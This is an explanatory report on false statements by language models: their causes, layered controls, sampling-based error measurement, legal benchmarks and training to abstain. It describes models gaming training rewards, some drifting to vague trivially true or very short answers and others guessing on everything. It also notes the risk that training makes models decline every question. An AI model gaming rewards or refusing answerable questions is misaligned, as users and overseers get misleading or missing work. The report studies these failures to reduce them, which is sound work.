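# Layered controls for generative AI outputs: training, generation-time rules and human review against false content

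## The three layers of control and the errors they are meant to stop

Generative AI systems produce text, images and other content on request. Organisations use those that produce text, which run on large language models, to draft letters, summarise files, answer customers and search case law. These models sometimes present as fact content that is false or that their sources do not support, which researchers call hallucination. The false sentences read just like the true ones. Many hallucinations are harmless, but a material error is a false or unsupported claim serious enough to change what a reader does or to cause loss.

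Organisations try to stop material errors at three stages. Developers train the model before delivering it, software enforces rules while an answer is on its way to the user, and people check the answer before anyone relies on it.

### How a language model writes

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer ends. Applications usually pick at random from the more likely tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, as Russinovich, Salem and colleagues explain in *The Price of Intelligence*, so a model might get a fact right 99 times in 100 and wrong the other time. An early error can also lead to more errors. If the answer to "Is the sky blue?" begins with "No", the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the sky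 is not blue.

A language model chooses each word by probability, and nothing in that process checks whether the resulting sentence is true. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels for true and false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow one. If the training text mentions the birthday once or never, the model has little to go on beyond what birthdays look like, so it produces a plausible date.

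In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

They also prove that errors of this sort follow from the statistics of pretraining. Take an easier task: sort statements into valid ones and errors, where half of the statements are valid. Any language model can double as a sorter, because one can read off the probability it gives to a statement and treat a high probability as a "yes". A model that sorts badly must also write badly. Roughly,

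error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting,

minus two corrections. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one), the other when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. It is tempting to blame all this on writing one word at a time, but the proof does not depend on that. It needs only a model that developers have fitted to the distribution of language.

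Later training lowers the error rate, though less than it could, partly because most tests score a lucky guess above an honest "I don't know". Modern assistants do hedge and decline, but according to *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, the tone of their answers is not reliably tied to the evidence. Unlike a database, which returns nothing when it has no matching record, a language model always returns something, and its answers come without error bars. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes a new method for estimating how uncertainty inside a network affects some of its predictions, but nobody has yet shown that it detects a chatbot's hallucinations.

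### Three kinds of false statement

A model can contradict a document the user has supplied. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the FDA rejected it. Anyone who has the article can find the mistake by reading it.

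A model that answers from memory, with no document to work from, can invent facts. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All the titles and years were wrong. Nothing in the answers shows that they are wrong, so the reader has to check another source to find out.

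A false citation is harder to spot when the source is real but does not contain what is attributed to it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. One, from Westlaw, generated the claim that a particular paragraph of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines jurisdictional. The Rules have no such paragraph, but a lawyer who checks only that the cited source exists will miss the error.

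AI-written reports often cite pages that do not support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write research reports from web sources. Another model then judged whether each cited page supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the claims were judged to be supported. Some of the claims that failed may still be true, because a claim also failed when the cited page did not settle it. The study appeared in May 2026, and newer models may do better.

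A model keeps no record that links a passage of its output to the documents behind it, as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains, so it predicts references just as it predicts the rest of its text. Fetching documents and adding them to the model's input helps, but ties claims to sources only imperfectly. Russinovich and colleagues include in their own article a reference that Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied, with a note that no paper by the cited author supports the statement it is cited for.

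Other writers divide the errors differently. Cossio distinguishes "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucinations and "faithfulness" from "factuality", with a good deal of overlap, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found the definitions in use so incompatible that they gave no overall frequency for any type. Someone who has to catch the errors needs to know whether to compare the text with the supplied document, the outside world or the cited page. None of these comparisons catches omissions. Russinovich and colleagues describe a summary of meningitis treatment in which every word matches the source, but which names the antibiotic and leaves out the steroid that reduces complications.

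### What each layer does, and who controls it

Remedies differ mainly in when they act. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort causes and remedies by stage (data, training and answering). They warn that faults carry over between stages, so a gap in the training data may cause an error only when the model answers. Later controls are therefore still needed after an early one has acted.

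Model shaping is training that follows a model's initial general training and changes how it answers. It happens before the model reaches users, and the developer, the company that trains the model, controls most of it. A deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or in its own work, can sometimes add a round of training on its own material. Shaping can make a model wrong less often, or more likely to decline to answer, over millions of answers, but it cannot guarantee that any particular answer is correct. It also cannot teach the model the terms of a contract that a client signed last week. Developers continue to update models after release, so a deployer's test results may not apply to the current version.

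Generation-time rules apply between the request and the delivery of the answer. The software around the model enforces them, regardless of the model's tendencies. In grounding, the best-known of these rules, the software gives the model source documents and requires it to base its answer on them. Other rules restrict the form of an answer or withhold it if it fails an automatic check. The deployer, or the firm that builds the application for it, controls this layer. The rules apply to each answer individually, which training cannot do. But software can enforce only what someone has turned into a test, and checking an answer against documents is only as reliable as the documents themselves.

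In human review, a person such as a lawyer, doctor or case handler checks an output and can correct or stop it before anyone uses it. The deployer decides how much time reviewers get and whether they may overrule the machine. Reviewers can know things that no file contains, such as what the client said on the phone, but they cannot give full attention to everything. Russinovich and colleagues call expert review one of the most reliable safeguards for critical uses, but note that some hallucinations are too subtle even for experts, and that people tire and are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs.

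### One letter, start to finish

In an invented example, a firm's model drafts 10,000 client letters a month, and 800 of them (8%) contain a material error. One letter answers a client who wants to leave a service contract that requires 60 days' notice.

Shaping took place long before the client wrote, and made the model somewhat more likely to leave a gap rather than fill it with a guess. When the request comes in, the firm's software fetches the contract, adds it to the model's input and instructs the model to rely on it. The draft still says 30 days, a common figure in contracts of that type.

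Next, an automatic check splits the letter into four factual claims, looks for each in the contract and finds three. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a check of this kind, in which three supported claims out of four give a score of 0.75. If the threshold for release is 0.85, the software holds the text and sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer opens the contract, finds the correct figure of 60 days and corrects the letter.

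Suppose the software instead fetches the client's previous contract, which did allow 30 days. All four claims match, so the score is a perfect 1 and the letter goes out without anyone reading it. The client gives notice too late and pays for another month.

### Catching errors and letting them through

The detection rate is the share of false outputs that a check or a reviewer catches. In the invented firm, the automatic check flags 60 of every 100 false letters, a detection rate of 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that a check wrongly flags, and at the firm it is 5%. With a higher threshold, the software holds back more of the false letters but also more of the sound ones. The choice of threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and Chaturvedi and colleagues want deployers to record their reasons for it so that someone is accountable.

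A model abstains when it says it does not know or declines to answer. Abstention replaces a possible error with a gap that a person has to fill. A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors but would be useless, so the abstention rate matters as well as the error rate.

The escape rate measures the errors that reach the firm's clients. It is the share of all outputs that are false and still get to the user after every layer. A false letter counts whether the check missed it or a reviewer read it and let it pass. The escape rate is a share of all letters, including sound ones, whereas the detection rate is a share of only the false ones.

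A single good check may still let too many errors through. One that catches 95% of unsupported answers misses one in twenty of them, which at high volume can mean thousands a month, as Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. This is the main reason for using several layers, but adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different letters. A second language model that judges the first one's draft may accept the same plausible falsehood. A search for the figure in the contract and a review by a colleague who knows the client fail for other reasons.

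### Two views of the remedy

Some people expect better models to eliminate hallucinations and make most of these controls unnecessary. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", as Nieman Lab reported. Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, observed that larger models hallucinate less. The article called waiting for better models a good strategy for teams with complex products and said better interface design would help in the meantime. Investors have also funded a start-up that is building AI meant not to hallucinate at all (Dina, 2026, *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*). Suleyman's date has passed, and in September 2025 OpenAI still called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models", while reporting that GPT-5 had significantly fewer of them. The missed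 date does not refute the trend. Even Chaturvedi and colleagues, who reject the view that better models will remove the problem, grant that hallucination rates fall from one release to the next.

Supporters of the second view hold that hallucination comes with this way of generating text and must be "governed rather than waited out". They argue that only the system around a fallible model can contain the errors, and Răduță and colleagues have built a commercial design on that premise. Supporters rely on the statistical bound from pretraining and on a theorem from computability theory, which Cossio sets out. The theorem defines a hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the one correct answer. For any computable model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers that disagrees with that model on infinitely many questions.

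The theorem gives weaker support than it seems to, because it shows that such questions exist but not how often anyone asks them. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepts the inevitability but denies that it explains the trouble people have with models in practice. The theorem also treats "I don't know" the same as a falsehood, since neither matches the correct answer. OpenAI, by contrast, separates the two. It argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline to answer. To decline well, a model needs some signal of when to do it, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

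Theory alone doesn't settle which view is right. Much depends on how low the error rate gets and which errors remain. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, suspected in 2025 that models already hallucinate less than humans, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways" (Business Today, 2025). If so, reviewers may not be used to looking for the errors that remain. At its volume, the invented firm would still have 100 false letters a month to catch even if it found a model that got only 1% of them wrong. It would have to count the errors in its own letters to know whether it had found such a model.

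## Measuring how often outputs are false and setting a tolerable rate

An organisation can estimate how often its model is wrong by checking a random sample of real outputs against their sources. Most of the work is in deciding what counts as an error and then finding the errors. A mistake in either step makes the estimate unreliable, however large the sample is.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

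The first step is to define material error in a way that fits the task. The firm in the invented example could list the claims that matter in its letters (notice periods, sums, dates, names of the parties) and treat any error in them as material. A broader definition, such as "serious enough to change what a reader does or to cause loss", is too general for someone who has to judge 400 letters in a row. A misspelt street name would be minor, unless it is in the address for serving notice. The firm also needs to decide how to classify borderline cases, such as a letter that gives the right notice period but the wrong clause number, or one that leaves out a fee. It should settle all this before anyone sees a result, because a firm that dislikes its count will be tempted to narrow the definition.

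The firm then numbers the month's 10,000 letters and has a computer pick 400 at random. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a client who doesn't spot a wrong notice period won't complain about it. Test requests written by staff are little better, because they tend to be tidier than real ones. Sampling drafts straight from the model measures the model's own error rate, while sampling letters as sent to clients measures the escape rate. Rare but dangerous letters need their own sample. If 200 of the month's letters concern the end of a lease, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to learn much from.

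Labellers next split each letter into claims to check one at a time. "Your contract of 3 March requires 60 days' notice in writing" makes three claims, about the contract's date, the notice period and the form of notice. Someone who judges the letter as a whole can easily miss one wrong figure in a fluent paragraph. Software can do some of this work, as the firm's automatic check does. *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations*, from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, describes a similar system built from language models. Harvey's researchers tune it until its judgements match those of human reviewers, so human labels remain the standard.

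Two people then label the same letters separately, with the sources open. Suppose that each of them finds a material error in 32 of the 400 letters, but that only 24 of these are the same letters. They agree on 24 false letters and 360 sound ones, which is 96% of the sample. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 8% of the letters at random would already agree on about 85%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes chance into account:

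kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.73. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. A common minimum is 0.60, though many texts recommend 0.80, according to Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results*. Their study shows that raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. They had small language models label medical answers, and one label marked answers that suggest lab tests or a specialist. Two of the models agreed on whether that label applied for 97.58% of the answers, yet their kappa was zero. Both answered "no" almost every time, and they did not agree on which answers deserved a "yes".

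A low kappa often means the definition is unclear, in which case the labellers discuss the letters they disagree on, rewrite the definition and label a fresh batch. In the invented example, a third person decides the 16 disputed letters and finds 8 of them false, which brings the total back to 32.

The labellers also grade how serious each error is. Say that 24 of the 32 false letters would cost about £50 each to put right, mostly in phone calls. Six would each cost a client an extra month's fees, about £200, and two would each make a client miss a deadline, at about £2,000. The average is about £200 per false letter, but the two missed deadlines account for about £4,000 of the £6,400 total.

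### How much a sample can show

The estimate is 32 out of 400, or 8%, but another 400 letters would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the firm drew many samples and worked out an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. A good method for low rates is Wilson's, where *p* is the rate in the sample, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96:

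( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 32 false letters in 400, this gives an interval of 5.7% to 11.1%, so the firm's model probably produces between 570 and 1,110 false letters a month. To halve the width of the interval, the firm needs a sample four times as large. With 1,600 letters and the same 8% rate, the interval would run from 6.8% to 9.4%. The total number of letters hardly affects the interval, so a sample of 400 is about as informative about a million letters as about 10,000.

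Small samples make it hard to tell whether a change has helped. Suppose the firm tries a new model and finds 20 false letters in a new sample of 400, or 5%. The interval is now 3.3% to 7.6%, which overlaps the old one, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve if both models had the same error rate. To have a four-in-five chance of confirming a real drop from 8% to 5%, the firm would need to label roughly 1,050 letters from each model.

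If a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For example, if the firm checks 300 letters and finds no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 false letters a month. At a 1% rate, the chance of drawing 300 sound letters in a row is 0.99^300, or just under 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 letters without an error.

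These intervals cover only sampling error. If the labellers overlook a quarter of the false letters, the true count is about 43 rather than the 32 they found, and a larger sample will not reveal the difference. Slipping in some letters with known errors gives an idea of how many they miss.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

The same errors can produce very different rates, depending on whether letters or claims are counted. If each of the 400 letters makes ten checkable claims, and the 32 false letters contain 40 false claims in total, then 8% of the letters are false but only 1% of the claims. A vendor would probably prefer to quote the 1%, but the 8% is more useful to the client, who receives a whole letter.

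Published benchmarks have the same problem. The widely quoted "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, leaves out every question the model got right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that they used a software agent to write 6,000 questions on 42 topics from authoritative sources, and to rewrite or drop the ambiguous ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. They also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough.

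The models answer from memory, without documents or web search, and under an instruction to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while an answer that admits to not knowing counts as not attempted. Three figures come out of this:

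accuracy = correct / all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (all questions − correct)

The current version has 3,000 questions. In early December 2026 the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, 12%. On the remaining 9% it gave a partial answer or none. The table shows how the 12% error rate changes with the denominator.

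| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| all questions | about 12% |
| questions it tried to answer | about 13% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | about 57% |

Because the published figures are rounded, the last one, 57%, could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. When the model did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. This does not mean that 57% of all its answers were wrong.

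On the original version of the test, two models gave about the same number of wrong answers even though one had more than twice the hallucination rate of the other. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, which were 84% of the total for Haiku but only 34.6% for Fable 5. Each model therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

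The hallucination rate is still useful for seeing how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge. The net score combines accuracy and errors, but a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. An organisation that counts errors in its own work should normally divide them by all outputs, because it can then multiply the rate by its monthly volume to estimate how many errors to expect.

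### Counting hallucinations in legal work

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is much closer than short factual questions are to the work of drafting a document from a client's files. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes one of its sample tasks, the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The model has to review eight important contracts and some other documents, find the clauses that take effect when the company changes hands, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The marking scheme has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the designers planted in the documents, and a memo that misses any one criterion fails.

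Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a separate implementation with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of law. Three AI judges mark each criterion, and the score for a task is the share of judges that find every criterion met. Since version 1.1, the score drops to zero if the work contains any material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. Artificial Analysis made this change because Harvey had found that hallucinations were a main factor when lawyers chose between two otherwise thorough documents. The benchmark also counts minor errors, but these don't affect the score.

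Artificial Analysis describes a two-stage check for hallucinations. One AI judge lists statements that seem false and quotes the evidence. A second judge tries to refute each item, and only those it cannot refute count as hallucinations. A statement qualifies if it contradicts a source document, attributes something to a document that does not contain it, or makes a specific claim about the case that has no basis in the files. The check excludes citations of statutes and case law, so an invented precedent would not trigger the penalty. AI judges also make mistakes, and the published counts include any that the second judge lets through.

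The best score in early December 2026 was 20.8%, for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2. That model met 94.4% of the individual criteria, but a typical task has 55 of them, so it missed about three per task on average. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96% of the criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored only 8.9%. Ranking the two models only by the share of criteria met would therefore favor the one that produces more material hallucinations.

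Astra for Law averaged 0.03 material hallucinations per task, or three or four over 120 tasks. With so few, the true rate could easily be twice as high. Because one document can contain several hallucinations, this average is not the share of tasks that had one.

### Why a public score does not carry over

An organisation cannot infer its own error rate from these tests, partly because scores depend on the choice of questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by reliability may not hold for questions of a different difficulty. The invented firm's letters are mostly routine and its software supplies the contract, so its error rate could be well below the benchmark figure, or above it if the contracts are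 badly scanned.

Results on one public test do not carry over to another. Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience, but in the legal benchmark it averages 0.75 material hallucinations per task at the same effort setting, against 0.03 for the best models. Knowing many facts is evidently a different skill from keeping to what a set of documents says. Scores also depend on the marking rules. Harvey (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on Harvey's older legal benchmark and 2.5% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, where one missed criterion fails the task. Vals AI, which runs the Legal Agent Benchmark with Harvey's tools, cautions that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

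Vendors' assurances are even weaker evidence than public scores. Before Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools in 2024, some providers had promised "hallucination-free" citations. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, reported that the tools hallucinated on at least one query in six. Public scores are still useful for shortlisting models, which the organisation can then test on its own work.

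### Setting a tolerable rate

Some errors will get through at any price the firm would be willing to pay, so it needs to decide how many it can accept. A simple way is to start from the loss:

tolerable rate = acceptable loss per month / (outputs per month × average loss per false output)

In the invented example, a false letter costs £200 on average. If all 800 false drafts reached clients, the firm would lose £160,000 a month. If it decides to accept a monthly loss of £20,000, it can tolerate 100 false letters a month, which is a tolerable rate of 1% of its 10,000 letters. This limit applies to the letters that clients receive, so the firm has to compare it with the escape rate, not the error rate of the drafts.

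The £20,000 figure is a matter of judgement. The firm should include its clients' losses, which are easy to leave out because they don't appear in its own accounts. It can sample letters its staff wrote before it adopted the model, since those contained errors too, and estimate what further checking would cost. Spending £30,000 a month to prevent the last 100 errors would mean paying £300 per error to avoid an average loss of £200, which makes sense only if some of those errors do harm that the average doesn't reflect.

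To be confident of meeting the limit, the firm needs the upper end of the interval, not just the estimate, to be below 1%. By the rule of three, 300 sent letters with no material errors is just enough. If the labellers find one error, the firm needs about 475 letters in total, and more with each further error.

The average is also uncertain, because so much of it comes from the two missed deadlines. Two letters in 400 is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.14% to 1.8%, so the drafts might contain between 14 and 180 such errors a month. At £2,000 each, those errors would cost between £28,000 and £360,000. The firm would do better to label more of the letters that involve a deadline and set a separate, stricter limit for them.

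For the worst errors, the tolerable rate may be too low to confirm by sampling. If the firm could accept only one ruinous letter a year, the rate would be 1 in 120,000, and the firm would need 360,000 letters without such an error, or three years of output, to show that it was meeting that rate. Where a mistake could do that much damage, the firm would need a person to check every letter, or would need to write the letters without the model.

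## Training a model to be right or to decline

A developer who wants a model to state fewer falsehoods can train it to get more answers right, or to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong. Published experiments have had more success with training models to decline. The hard part is getting the model to decline only the questions it would get wrong, because similar training can make it decline everything.

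### How developers shape a model

The simplest form of model shaping is fine-tuning on chosen answers. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had a model write eight answers to each prompt, checked the claims in them and fine-tuned the model on the most accurate answer. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, asked a model each training question 256 times. If it never answered a question correctly, they replaced that question's answer in the training data with "I don't know".

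Developers have to choose the answers used for fine-tuning with care. Fine-tuning a model on facts it did not absorb in pretraining can make it hallucinate more, because this trains it to make claims that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the answer marked as better relative to the other. Chen and colleagues paired the two answers that differed most in accuracy, but only if their lengths were within 10% of each other. Otherwise the model might have learned to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones.

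In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and a program gives each one a reward. Most of the experiments described here use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, perhaps eight, and the program compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

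Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Developers also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour. This keeps the model from losing its other abilities as training increases the reward.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

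Developers mostly judge models by accuracy. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that this scoring is why hallucinations persist through later training.

They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not fix this as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, notes that developers use these scores to select training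 data, model designs and training methods, so the incentive affects all of development.

If the argument is right, a model trained on accuracy alone should stop declining to answer. Wei and colleagues found this when they tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions without giving it any documents. Before reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the model declined about 15% of the questions. Afterward it declined none, and its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3% of all questions.

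In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that abstention also disappeared on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The effect on errors was mixed. Llama's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% of all questions, because the training also made it right far more often. Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, had declined 32.5% of the questions before training, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Training on accuracy can therefore reduce errors, but the model then guesses at everything it doesn't know.

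### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose taking off points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. The −ct on both sides cancels, leaving c > t. Answering is therefore better than declining only when the model's confidence exceeds t.

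| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. When t is 0, this is ordinary accuracy scoring, with no penalty for wrong answers, so every guess is worth making. The 2026 article shows that rewarding the model for declining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores t and a wrong answer scores 0. A guess with probability c of being right then scores c on average, so guessing is better than declining only when c is above t.

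The right threshold depends on what errors cost. Suppose that in the invented firm it takes £5 of staff time to fill a gap in a letter, and that a false letter still costs £200 on average. When the model is unsure of a notice period, writing its best guess costs (1 − c) × £200 on average, which is less than the £5 for leaving a gap only if the model is more than 97.5% sure. That threshold corresponds to a penalty of 39.

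The rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that is 97.5% confident but right only 80% of the time will still guess too often.

### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

Wei and colleagues used the penalty in a training method, TruthRL, which gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability c of being right, its expected reward for answering is c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1, which is higher than the reward for declining when c is above one half.

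Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". A reward that gives credit only for right answers scores both the same, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. With TruthRL's reward, "I don't know" scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the average rises above 0 and declining becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore discourage declining on questions the model usually gets right and encourage it on those it usually gets wrong.

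Wei and colleagues' best-known result is for Llama-3.1-8B on the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents supplied. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of all questions, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. Nearly all of this drop in wrong answers came from declining more often. The model declined 48.5% of questions, up from about 15%.

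A threshold of one half is too low for most professional work. A model that followed it perfectly would still state a notice period in a client's letter when it was only 51% sure the period was correct.

### Checking whole answers against web pages

TruthRL needs questions with a known right answer. Chen and colleagues designed a reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, that also works for longer texts. They started from real conversations between people and chatbots and used GPT-4.1 to pick out the prompts that called for checkable facts. They then ran a Google search for each prompt, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three.

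During training, the model writes an answer and a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checks the whole answer against the passages for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any, however long the answer is.

An answer that says "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. If only the reward mattered, declining would never do worse than answering, which amounts to a threshold of 1. The KL penalty keeps the model answering, because declining everything would take it far from its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues set this penalty too low, the model wrote very short answers that contained little to contradict. Tripling the penalty stopped this. They also ended training early if the model's score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

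They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and compared the results with four other training methods. Two were the fine-tuning and the preference pairs described above. The other two used reinforcement learning. One rewarded answers according to a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, and the other used VeriScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. VeriScore is a continuous reward, so an answer can score anywhere from 0 to 1.

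The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. It reports false claims as a share of all claims in long answers, averaged over Biography, which asks for people's life stories, and WildHallucination, which covers a wider range of topics. It reports wrong answers as a share of all short questions, averaged over PopQA, a test of factual recall, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

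| Training of Qwen3-8B | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate answer | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Preference pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Continuous reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

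Chen and colleagues report a 39.3% relative reduction in false claims, from 61.9% to 37.5%. On Biography alone, the rate fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average rate of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, with a larger drop on PopQA (71.2% to 26.8%) than on GPQA (50.0% to 28.3%). The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved, from 66.2% to 37.7% false claims in long answers and from 68.7% to 41.9% wrong short answers.

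The trained model left out little correct information. In Biography, the average answer shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, the trained model declined 55.2% of the questions and was right on 40.2% of those it answered, up from 22.3% before training. When Chen and colleagues required it to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not erased the facts.

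On AlpacaEval, the score fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8% with the continuous one. The continuous reward had a much smaller effect on the average across all ten tests of general ability, lowering it from 61.6 to 59.6, while the binary reward raised it to 62.2.

A continuous reward is easy to exploit. If three of an answer's four claims have support, it scores 0.75, and adding four obvious truths raises the score to 0.875 without correcting the error. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore drifted towards vague statements that were trivially true. The binary reward stays at 0 until the error is gone. It is also lenient, since a claim passes if the saved pages don't address it. The tests for long answers counted such claims as false, however, so the improvement holds under a stricter standard.

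Even after this training, more than a third of the claims in long answers were false. Both models were small and answered from memory, so these rates are weak evidence of how a large model would perform when working from a client's contract. The method is also harder to use for long documents, because if every draft in a group contains at least one error, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

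### Models that learn to decline everything

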